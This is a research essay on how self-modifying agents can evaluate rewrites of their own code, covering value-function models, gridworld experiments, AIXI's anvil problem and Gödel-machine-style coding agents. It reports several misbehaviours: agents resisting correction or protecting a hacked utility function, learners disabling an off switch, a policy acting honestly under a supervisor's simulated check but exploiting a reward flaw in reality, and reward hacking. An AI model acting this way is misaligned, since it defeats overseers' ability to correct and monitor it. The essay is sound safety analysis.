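### How little of the new behaviour is on record

Suppose that at each step the new code picks an action that the old code picks with probability 0.05. Ten such steps in a row occur in the old record with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$. An agent that acted a thousand times per second would wait about 300 years for one example. To estimate the new code's value from such a run, importance weighting multiplies one ratio for each step:

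$$\prod_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid h_k)} = \left(\frac{1}{0.05}\right)^{10} = 20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$$

If the record did contain one such run, the estimate would count it ten trillion times. That run would cover only ten steps, which carry 65 per cent of the discounted weight when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Covering 99 per cent of it takes 44 steps, and a run of that length would be counted about $10^{57}$ times.

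A smaller change in behaviour is much easier to evaluate. If the new code departs from the old at only one of the ten steps, and the old code picks the shared action with probability 0.95 at the other nine, the old code produces the run with a probability of about 0.03, so the run gets a weight of about 32. The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. Reversing a single comparison could make the agent take its lowest-rated action at every step.

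An agent can partly make up for this missing experience with a model of its environment. If the payoff of B never depends on what came before, a hundred scattered trials of B are enough to estimate what code that always takes B would earn. But scattered trials cannot confirm that assumption. Taking B ten times in a row might trigger a trap, or people might respond differently once the agent always takes B.

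### Actions that choose the next policy

In their model of self-modification, Everitt and colleagues treat every action as a pair:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; \pi_{t+1})$$

The environment receives the world action $\check{a}_t$, and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ chooses the next pair. Using A in the ordinary way means choosing A paired with the present policy, while R is any pair that contains a different policy. The new policy may rewrite itself again at the next step. The agent refers to policies by names, such as the texts of programs. There are more policies than names, so the agent cannot select every policy. In a second version of the model, the action selects the next utility function $u_{t+1}$, and the agent then acts optimally for that function.

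The agent in the model can make any change it can name to its own code at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstate its powers because they expect that if an agent with unlimited means leaves its code alone, an agent with fewer opportunities will too.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

To evaluate a pair, the agent needs to know which policy will choose the later actions and which utility function will score the results. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that answer these questions differently. On the scale used so far, with $\pi$ as the policy under evaluation, they are

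$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(ha_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q(ha_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(ha_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent scores outcomes with its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if no rewrite could affect them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the rewritten policy will choose its later actions.

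The table gives the values of three actions: taking A once while keeping the current code, installing code that earns nothing, and permanently adopting a utility function that scores every outcome as 10. The realistic value for the third action assumes that an agent that likes all outcomes equally stops taking A.

| Value function | Keep the code | Install code that earns nothing | Score everything as 10 |
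|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command, because no other policy can have a higher value, and afterwards it only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case, its only goal is its own survival. A realistic agent doesn't submit the command, because it predicts that its later self would play worse chess.

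The ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so. It may damage its own program by accident because the damage doesn't lower its value estimates. Everitt and colleagues expect this behaviour from agents whose designers modelled them as separate from the environment, which is how AIXI models itself.

### When the option to rewrite is harmless

Everitt and colleagues prove that the option does no harm to a realistic agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in force at step $t$, after any number of rewrites. For every history $h$ that the agent's own choices produce,

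$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h, \pi_1(h))$$

where the subscript 1 means that the original utility function does the scoring. Whatever code the agent has by then, its next action is as good as the one the original code would have chosen.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering new code that would choose badly after some percept. The model requires the agent to assign every percept a positive probability, so installing the code is worth strictly less than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal agent therefore rejects the code, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That weaker statement also holds for the ignorant agent, which is indifferent between rewriting itself and not.

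In this model, R can never be worth more than keeping the code, because an optimal policy already prescribes the best action after every history. In the first example, R was worth 7.2 because the old code would have gone on earning 5. Real agents have reason to rewrite themselves mainly when their present code is not optimal, and the theorem does not cover this case.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which policy each action installs, so the problem of estimating R does not arise. Everitt and colleagues call learning about the consequences of self-modification an important next step. "As good" means as good according to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly believes B will yield 10 forever may install code that always takes B, and this is harmless by the theorem's definition.

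This assumes that percepts depend only on the agent's world actions, not on the code that chose them. The assumption fails when an interviewer reads an applicant's source code, and it fails for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. In such cases, a rewrite can change how others treat the agent before the new code has done anything.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only on-policy, so the new code may act arbitrarily badly after histories it should never reach. For example, the new code might take A at every step, as the old code did, but stop working if the agent ever took B. The realistic agent values both programs at 5, so it may install either. If a hardware fault later made the agent take B, the old code would go back to A, but the new code would earn nothing from then on.

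The agent may even remove the routine that would have corrected its estimates. If its code tries B at random once in a hundred steps, and it believes that B gives a reward of 0, the trials lower its expected reward per step from 5 to 4.95. It therefore expects to gain 0.05 per step by deleting them. If B really gives 10, deleting the trials removes the agent's chance of finding out. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may turn themselves into non-exploring ones for this reason. They add that such an agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified utility function.

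### Agents that are not perfectly rational

The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model but give the agent one of four imperfections, and calculate how far its total utility can fall short of what it could have obtained. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the total is a plain discounted sum, so the largest possible total is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The examples in the table use this $\gamma$ and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

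| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\; 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| Beliefs off by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 |
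| Discount factor too low | depends on both discount factors | constant over time |

The loss can grow exponentially only when the agent chooses imperfectly. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent decides at step 1, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to $\varepsilon$ can accept any $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the largest loss it can accept grows about tenfold with every 22 steps of delay.

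The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent treats options as equally good if their values differ by less than 0.01, and it is offered code that takes A for 59 steps and then does nothing for ever. Stopping then reduces the code's value by $0.9^{59} \times 5$, which is just under 0.01, so the agent may install it. Sixty steps later the agent earns 0 instead of 5. An agent that cannot rewrite itself may also misjudge its options by 0.01, but it chooses again at every step, so it never falls more than 0.01 behind.

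The bound is an average over percepts, so the agent may also install code that fails completely after a percept to which it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is again below 0.01.

Tětek and colleagues concede that the deterioration doesn't matter to anyone who really values the future at the agent's discount rate, because the losses come too late to count for much. But designers often discount only because long-range planning is too hard to compute, and they still care about what the agent does in a thousand steps. The results also describe the worst case, so an imperfect agent need not deteriorate this way, and the model leaves out human operators who could repair the agent.

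### The bound for inaccurate beliefs

For an agent that knows little about R, the relevant imperfection is inaccurate beliefs. Tětek and colleagues find this imperfection much less dangerous, because a perfect optimiser with nearly correct beliefs never installs code that it expects to be worse.

The bound follows from how forecasts drift apart. If the agent's forecast of each percept is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, one can match the predicted course of events with the real one so that they still agree after $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The value estimate for any policy is then wrong by at most

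$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The loss can be twice as large, because the agent may overestimate the value of the policy it chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. The bound rises quickly as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the possible loss is 99.5 out of a maximum of 100.

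Tětek and colleagues require the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ after every history and for every action, including those the agent has never taken. Ordinary learning doesn't achieve this, because forecasts for rarely taken actions can be much less accurate than the overall forecast. If the error for B is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the possible loss is 9.5 out of 10. If the agent has never taken B and is sure it pays 0 when it really pays 10, the error for B is 1 and the bound exceeds everything the agent could earn. In this analysis, inaccurate beliefs are therefore harmless only if the agent already has good estimates of untried actions.

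### Choosing among many rewrites

So far R has stood for one rewrite, but an agent that can edit its code can choose among all the programs it could write. If it estimates the value of each and picks the highest, it will tend to pick a program whose value it has greatly overestimated, as it would with any set of rarely tried actions. Suppose there are a million candidate programs, each truly worth 3, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.9 on average. This is more than the 5 that the agent's present code is worth, so the agent replaces that code with a program worth 3.

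An agent that overestimates the value of an ordinary action corrects the estimate by trying it. Self-modification removes much of this protection. If the agent overestimates a rewrite and installs a bad program, that program has to detect the low payoffs and restore the old code. It may be unable to do so, or its utility function may not rate the results as bad. An agent that underestimates every rewrite keeps its old code and misses only the improvements it could have made.

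Errors in the agent's estimates are unlikely to be independent, since similar programs behave alike and a mistake about one will often apply to the others. This leaves fewer separate chances for an overestimate, but a shared mistake could still make a whole family of programs look too good. Pessimistic estimates avoid this problem, but only by ruling out every rewrite for which the agent has no evidence.

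### The whisky and gold experiment

Learning algorithms differ in how they respond to an action that damages their later choices. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this on a board of cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and loses 1 point per step. Reaching a gold coin earns 50 points and ends the episode. A flask of whisky on the direct route earns the agent 5 points but raises its exploration rate to 0.9. After that, nine moves in ten are random, and the agent makes the move it prefers only about a third of the time. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, and it would do best to walk around the flask.

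Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, for a million steps, and it learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced only the Q-learning update with that of SARSA, the algorithm learned to avoid the flask and received more reward.

The difference lies in the learning targets. Q-learning values the cell with the whisky, and every later cell, using the highest estimate among the next moves. It thus calculates what a drunk agent would earn by walking straight to the gold, so the 5 points appear to bring no loss. More experience doesn't help, because the algorithm estimates the value of a policy that the drunk agent cannot carry out. SARSA uses the move that the agent makes next, which is usually random once the agent is drunk, so its estimate for drinking reflects the low returns of drunk episodes.

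Leike and colleagues saw the same effect when they let Rainbow's target include the rewards of three actual steps instead of one. Rainbow then quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so they switched this feature off for the comparison. They explained the results by saying that off-policy learners estimate the best policy as if they could follow it, while on-policy learners adapt to their own deficiencies.

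### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation needs a correction. In their model the agent has a policy $\pi$, but something may interfere before an action takes place, so the executed action follows a different distribution,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

The action an agent executes can differ from the one it chose because of damage, a supervisor's override, or the effect of the whisky. When this can happen, SARSA has two versions, both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the next executed action in its learning target, while Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt compared them with Q-learning and with an evolution strategy, which varies a whole policy and keeps the variants with the highest total reward.

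They used a smaller board on which a drunk agent's random moves tended to lead away from the gold. They also tested an off-switch environment, in which a tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the tile by first taking a detour to press a button, but the designers want it not to press the button.

| Algorithm | Next action in the learning target | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
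|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimate | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | a draw from the agent's policy | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the executed one | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | none, since it compares total rewards | no | yes |

Virtual Sarsa drinks even though it is on-policy, so whether an agent drinks depends on which next action its learning target uses. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values of an environment without interference if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. For Virtual Sarsa, the policy must also approach one that always takes the highest-rated action. Both behave like what Everitt and colleagues call ignorant agents. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one, and in some environments it has no stable solution to converge to.

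No algorithm in the table passes both tests, because each one either takes account of interference or ignores it. A designer who wants the agent to avoid damage and accept interruption must treat the two differently. If the agent records the action it chose instead of the one it executed, the whisky's effect counts as part of the environment. A Q-learning agent then learns that choosing to move right while drunk often leads elsewhere, and it avoids the flask. For interruptions, the designer would have the agent record the executed action, so that it keeps ignoring them. This works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice in the present state.

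In a third experiment, the interference depended on the whole policy. The agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it could work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in each case. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task, and the agent received a penalty of 3.

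In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and received a reward of about −3. Empirical Sarsa learned that choosing reality led to low reward, so it settled for a reward of 1 in the simulation. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, behaving honestly in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. It succeeded because it assigned values to whole policies, as an estimate for R must also do. Langlois and Everitt note that the supervisor would arguably prefer the agents that earned less, because their failures exposed the flaw.

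In all these experiments, the agents learned about the harmful action by taking it many times. Leike and colleagues limited episodes to 100 steps, so a million steps contained at least 10,000 episodes, and the agent began each one sober. Empirical Sarsa avoids the whisky because it drank it in earlier episodes and the environment reset it afterward. An agent can't learn about a permanent rewrite of its own code through repeated trials like these, because the environment doesn't undo the change.

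### Language models in 2026

Language models use knowledge from their training to judge an action they have not yet taken in the test. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave the whisky problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the flask as an item worth 5 points and did not mention that it would randomise later moves. With a fixed prompt, both models planned a path through the item and typically scored about 1, while the safe route scores 44. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference.

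Gallego then let the models review their own results. After one round of three episodes, they avoided the item, even when the only feedback was the reward. The reward in this environment reflected the damage. When the reward did not reflect the damage, reviewing it could make behaviour worse. In a boat race with a loophole in the reward, Claude sailed the course correctly with a fixed prompt, but typically went round the wrong way after reviewing its rewards.

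Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that four other models nearly solved the whisky problem without any practice, with average scores between 43.8 and 47.9. The contrast may arise because these models chose one move at a time and could react to what happened, and because their prompt did not advertise the 5 points. The scores do not show whether the models avoided the whisky. If the safe route yields 44, as in Gallego's version, three of the four averages are too high for an agent that always took it, so those models probably drank in some episodes and still reached the gold.

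In both tests, the whisky can at most disturb the moves that the environment carries out. It does not change the language model that plans the moves and reviews the results, so Gallego's models could recognise their mistake with unimpaired judgement. If R had changed the model itself, the changed model would have had to judge whether the change was a mistake.

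## How an agent could learn what changes to its code do

An agent that cannot safely try action R on itself could learn about R from small, reversible disturbances to its own hardware, from proofs about the new code, or from running the new code in a copy.

### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers run a very good approximation to AIXI on a computer inside a robot's head, and the robot can drop an anvil on that computer. AIXI can learn how anvils fall and what they do to computers, including one that looks like its own. But because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs, it cannot represent the fact that this computer produces those actions. This limitation is called the anvil problem, and it also means that AIXI would give up no reward to stop a cosmic ray from altering the memory that holds its decision rule.

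AIXI may still avoid the anvil for other reasons. It may expect its percepts to end, which counts as a reward of 0 forever, or the designer may add sensors that lower the reward whenever something hits the robot. People long believed in immaterial souls and still mostly protected their heads, but they also felt pain, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. A pain signal protects an agent before the agent understands what it means, but only against harm that triggers the signal early enough to respond, and a change to the agent's code may not trigger it.

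The same limitation can make AIXI miss out on reward even when nothing is destroyed. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. In one simulated game, a robot carries goods worth \$1 and a second robot carries goods worth \$100. The second robot will trade only if the other robot's first eight memory registers contain a simple program that is certain to drop the \$1 goods at the next step. A short hard-coded program can meet this condition and get the \$100 goods, but AIXItl never can, however long it trains, because it controls only its output register.

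One could object that this game punishes an agent for having readable code. In a milder game, the second robot measures only the heat of the first robot's processor. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2. The first robot can get 3 by exploiting the second, but working out how takes a long computation that heats the processor. If the second robot detects the heat and defends itself, both get 1. AIXItl cannot pause its computations, so it runs hot and gets 1. A robot that always ran equally hot might do better, because its temperature would reveal nothing about its plans and the other robot might learn to ignore it.

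Connecting AIXItl's output to its program memory would not solve the problem. After the first step, a different program would be running, probably a useless one because AIXItl starts with no knowledge of what its edits do. A safer design would run each edited program for a while and then restore the original from a backup that the edited program cannot reach. The agent could then learn from many edits, as it learns from many trials of B.

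A more radical approach removes the boundary between agent and environment. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled the agent as a collection of bits inside the computation that produces its universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt the theory is useful, because it assumes so little.

### Recomputing past choices

Action corruption can give AIXI indirect evidence about its hardware. Suppose engineers pass a weak current through the robot's computer, so that the agent chooses A but the robot does B, and the reward is 0. What the agent learns depends on whether its history records A or B.

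AIXI's definition determines its behaviour only after histories it could have produced itself. It needs an additional rule for histories that contain an action it would not have chosen. The simplest rule is to accept the executed actions as given and act optimally from there, like someone who takes over a half-finished game from a weaker player. Under this rule, the history contains B followed by a reward of 0, so the agent lowers its estimate for B and learns nothing about the current.

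The off-policy version of AIXI reconstructs its choices from its percepts:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent works out its first choice, then its second choice given the first choice and the first percept, and so on. These choices replace the executed actions in its history. In the example, the history now contains A, followed by the sight of the robot doing B and a reward of 0, so the agent can learn that choosing A under a current may lead to B. This requires more computation, since the agent has to recalculate every earlier choice.

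A theorem describes how well this works. Let $f(a' \mid h, a)$ be the probability that the robot executes $a'$ when the agent has chosen $a$, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the chosen action, applies the corruption $f$ internally, and then responds as $\mu$ would. Then

$$V_\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

The left side is the value off-policy AIXI obtains in the true environment when its actions are corrupted. The right side is the value ordinary AIXI obtains when nobody interferes with its choices but the environment's rules include the same corruption.

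The proof compares the probabilities of percepts. Once a sequence of percepts is fixed, so are the recomputed choices. In both cases, the probability of the sequence is

$$\sum_{a'_1 \dots a'_t}\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} f(a'_k \mid h_k, a^*_k)\; \mu(e_k \mid h_k, a'_k)$$

where $h_k$ contains the executed actions and percepts before step $k$. Rewards are part of the percepts, so equal probabilities give equal values.

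If $f$ and $\mu$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's candidate environments. Off-policy AIXI therefore handles corruption as well as AIXI handles any other computable environment. It also has AIXI's weaknesses, so a bad prior can still mislead it, and it may stop exploring too soon.

### From mild tampering to the anvil

Engineers could teach this version of AIXI about its hardware before they give it strong arms. Suppose a weak current corrupts one action in ten, a stronger current corrupts three in ten, and the effect stops when the engineers switch the current off. If the agent already knows some physics, it needs only a short addition to that knowledge to explain these results. The same explanation predicts that crushing the circuits would corrupt every later action. Dropping the anvil might then mean a reward of 0 for ever, so the agent would keep taking A for a reward of 5.

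This last inference depends on the prior. The theorem does not prove it, because the record fits equally well with a hypothesis that currents interfere with actions but anvils do not. The engineers can help by testing several kinds of mild interference, which makes a hypothesis that exempts only anvils look more contrived.

Christiano's worry about Model 2, in which the agent's choices have no effect, applies here too. The informal reply also applies, that an agent can hardly predict its own choices from the physics of its computer. This reply is stronger for off-policy AIXI, because that agent recomputes its choices exactly.

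Gains in computing power may be harder to predict than losses. A real robot would run an approximation to AIXI that improved with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past choices, find that some of the new answers differ from what it did, and treat the differences as corruption that the upgrade removed. It could then learn to seek upgrades. Nobody has proved that this would happen, because the approximation's answers may change erratically as its computing power grows.

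An agent can often learn what a weaker version of itself would do by running one. It generally can't run a version ten times as powerful until it has the computing power to do so. It could extrapolate from earlier upgrades, but the estimate would become less reliable the more the new version differed from any in its record.

### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. In a 2007 account, the machine's initial software contains a utility function and axioms about its hardware, its own code and what its designer knows of the environment. A proof searcher systematically generates pairs of proofs and programs. When it finds a valid proof that running a program would improve the machine's code, the machine runs that program.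 The rewrite may change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The machine must prove more than that the new code beats the old habit. It has to compare rewriting now with continuing the search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. With a discount factor of 0.9, R was worth 7.2 if the new code earned 8 per step, compared with 5 for A. Suppose that this new code no longer searches for improvements. If the present searcher will find code that earns 10 after one more step, waiting is worth

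$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10) = 8.6$$

so a proof that 7.2 is more than 5 does not justify R. Because of this stricter comparison, *Goedel Machines* can prove that the machine's rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what any formal system can prove.

If the Gödel machine's axioms do not determine the reward for B, the machine cannot prove that code that takes B would get more reward than code that takes A. If the axioms give B a 0.9 probability of yielding a reward of 10, the machine can prove that code that takes B has a higher expected reward, but only by assuming that the 0.9 is correct. The Gödel machine therefore still needs a prior for untried actions, which its designer has to write into the axioms.

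*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs of this kind are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Its example is a coding agent given an extra tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the agent's tasks and on how its language model was trained, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse the agent in another.

An agent also faces a logical obstacle to trusting a stronger successor. Suppose the new code will act only on what it can prove. The agent cannot check all those proofs in advance, because a stronger successor will find proofs the agent has not found. It could instead try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" for every statement $S$. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, including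 false ones. An agent with consistent axioms therefore cannot prove that everything provable is true, either for a successor that shares those axioms or for its own future reasoning.

The agent may still be able to prove that a weaker set of axioms is reliable. If it starts with the strongest of ten sets, each of which can be used to prove only the weaker ones reliable, it can approve at most nine successive rewrites this way, and each successor can prove less than the one before. It can also approve changes whose results it can check directly, such as a faster sorting routine that provably returns the same lists. An agent that accepts strong evidence instead of proof avoids the obstacle, but it has to obtain that evidence.

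### Trying a rewrite in a copy

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with experiment. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
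3. The system tests the new version on programming tasks in an isolated environment.
4. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The parent survives whatever happens to the copy, so a bad rewrite wastes only the time and money spent on the test. The system can therefore try many versions of R and compare them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure for 80 iterations on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. Success on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, and on the 50 tasks used during the search it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published results for reduced versions of the system:

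| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The initial agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

When the initial agent made all the changes, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not require agents to get better at making improvements. Without the archive, nearly all of the gain disappeared, because one bad rewrite damaged every later version. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a system that always discarded such versions would not have produced it.

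The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's test score as a guide to how good that agent's next changes to its own code will be. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that editing one's own code is a programming task. The system uses the agent's language model to choose a feature that looks promising, and it does not assign a number to a change before running it.

Other systems change themselves while they run. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools for itself during a task. If such an agent has no intact copy of its original program, it depends on the altered one to detect and repair a mistake.

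### How many trials a comparison needs

Test results vary by chance, so a new version can look better than its parent without being better. Suppose that the parent succeeds on half of all tasks and the new version on 55 per cent. A designer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, in either direction, when there is no difference. The number of independent trials needed for each version is

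$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.50\times 0.50 + 0.55\times 0.45\right]}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

| Trials per version | Smallest rise from 50% that the test detects with 80% probability |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 24 points |
| 200 | about 14 points |
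| 500 | about 9 points |
| 1,560 | about 5 points |

Zhang and colleagues tested each version on 10 SWE-bench tasks, then on 60 if it passed the first stage, and on 200 if it was among the best. These samples are large enough to establish the total gain of 30 points, but not most single-step changes of a few points. Testing two versions on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because differences in task difficulty affect both alike.

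Choosing the version with the highest score adds a further error. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 50 per cent and their results on 60 tasks were independent, the highest score would be about 66 per cent on average. The larger test would lower the winner's expected score to about 55 per cent, which is still 5 points too high because the 200 tasks include the original 60. Only a test on entirely new tasks would remove the bias.

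### Judging a version by its descendants

An agent that programs well may still be poor at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) measured the correlation between a version's own score and the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-improving coding agent, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

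Their own system estimates a version's promise from its whole family, which they call a clade:

$$\text{estimated promise} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the version and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the version and its descendants}}$$

Suppose one version solves 6 tasks out of 10 and its descendants solve 4 out of 20, so the family's rate is 10/30, or 33 per cent. Another version solves 4 out of 10 and its descendants 14 out of 20, so its family's rate is 60 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first version if both had the same number of offspring, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours the second. It estimates the value of an untried change from the results of related changes, and uses Thompson sampling so that families with few results still have some chance of being chosen.

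The family rate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, with each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it. The calculation left out the branch with the best descendant, so that the descendant's own score did not count toward the prediction. Without the weights, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.51, only slightly above 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA.

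After 800 attempts at the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and SICA's 30. All three had started at 24. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The saving in computation is clearer, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts and could not continue modifying itself.

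In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the system had not used, it rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. A leading agent designed by people, using the same language model, solved one task fewer than that (39.6 per cent).

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that an agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew the true promise of each family. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that every test can be repeated under the same conditions, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that each rewrite uses exactly one unit of the budget. Schmidhuber's original machine runs only once, so it cannot repeat tests. The result therefore applies to rewrites that can be tested repeatedly, but not to an agent that installs R in its only copy of itself.

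### Forecasting the result of a rewrite

Some systems from 2026 also let agents change how they make changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines a program that solves tasks with one that edits both the task solver and itself. Without being told to, the agents developed ways to measure their own performance and pass lessons on to later generations.

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to this system. Before the system runs a new version, a language model reads the proposed change, the parent's results and the history of earlier changes, and predicts the outcome of each task. It distinguishes wrong answers from missing ones, which need different repairs. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's usual bias, is below the parent's score, the agent gets one chance to revise the change. Suppose the parent scored 30 per cent, the forecast is 33 per cent,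 and forecasts have been 5 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 28 per cent, so the agent revises the change.

The system then tests the version regardless of the forecast, which gives it new data on the forecaster's errors. Every few generations, the agent proposes a revised forecaster, which the system adopts only if it predicts the next batch of results better than the current one. In 28 comparisons across five coding runs, the proposed forecaster had the smaller error 19 times. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence that the forecasters improved is suggestive but not strong.

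The effect on the agents was larger. On 166 programming tasks that the search had not used, the median improvement over the initial agent was 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without. Part of this gain came from using more computation. With total computation held equal, the forecasts improved a measure of progress over the whole search by 10.9 per cent. A forecaster that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics also helped agents learn to grade mathematics more than a new forecaster did. Some knowledge of what code changes do therefore seems to carry over to an unfamiliar field.

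These forecasts come from many recorded rewrites and their results. An agent considering its first rewrite would have to rely on the language model's general knowledge or on records from other agents. Current agents also have limited skill at designing agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI agents were asked to build other agents. They rarely matched human designs, and the researchers marked some runs for cheating.

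### When repeated improvement prevents learning

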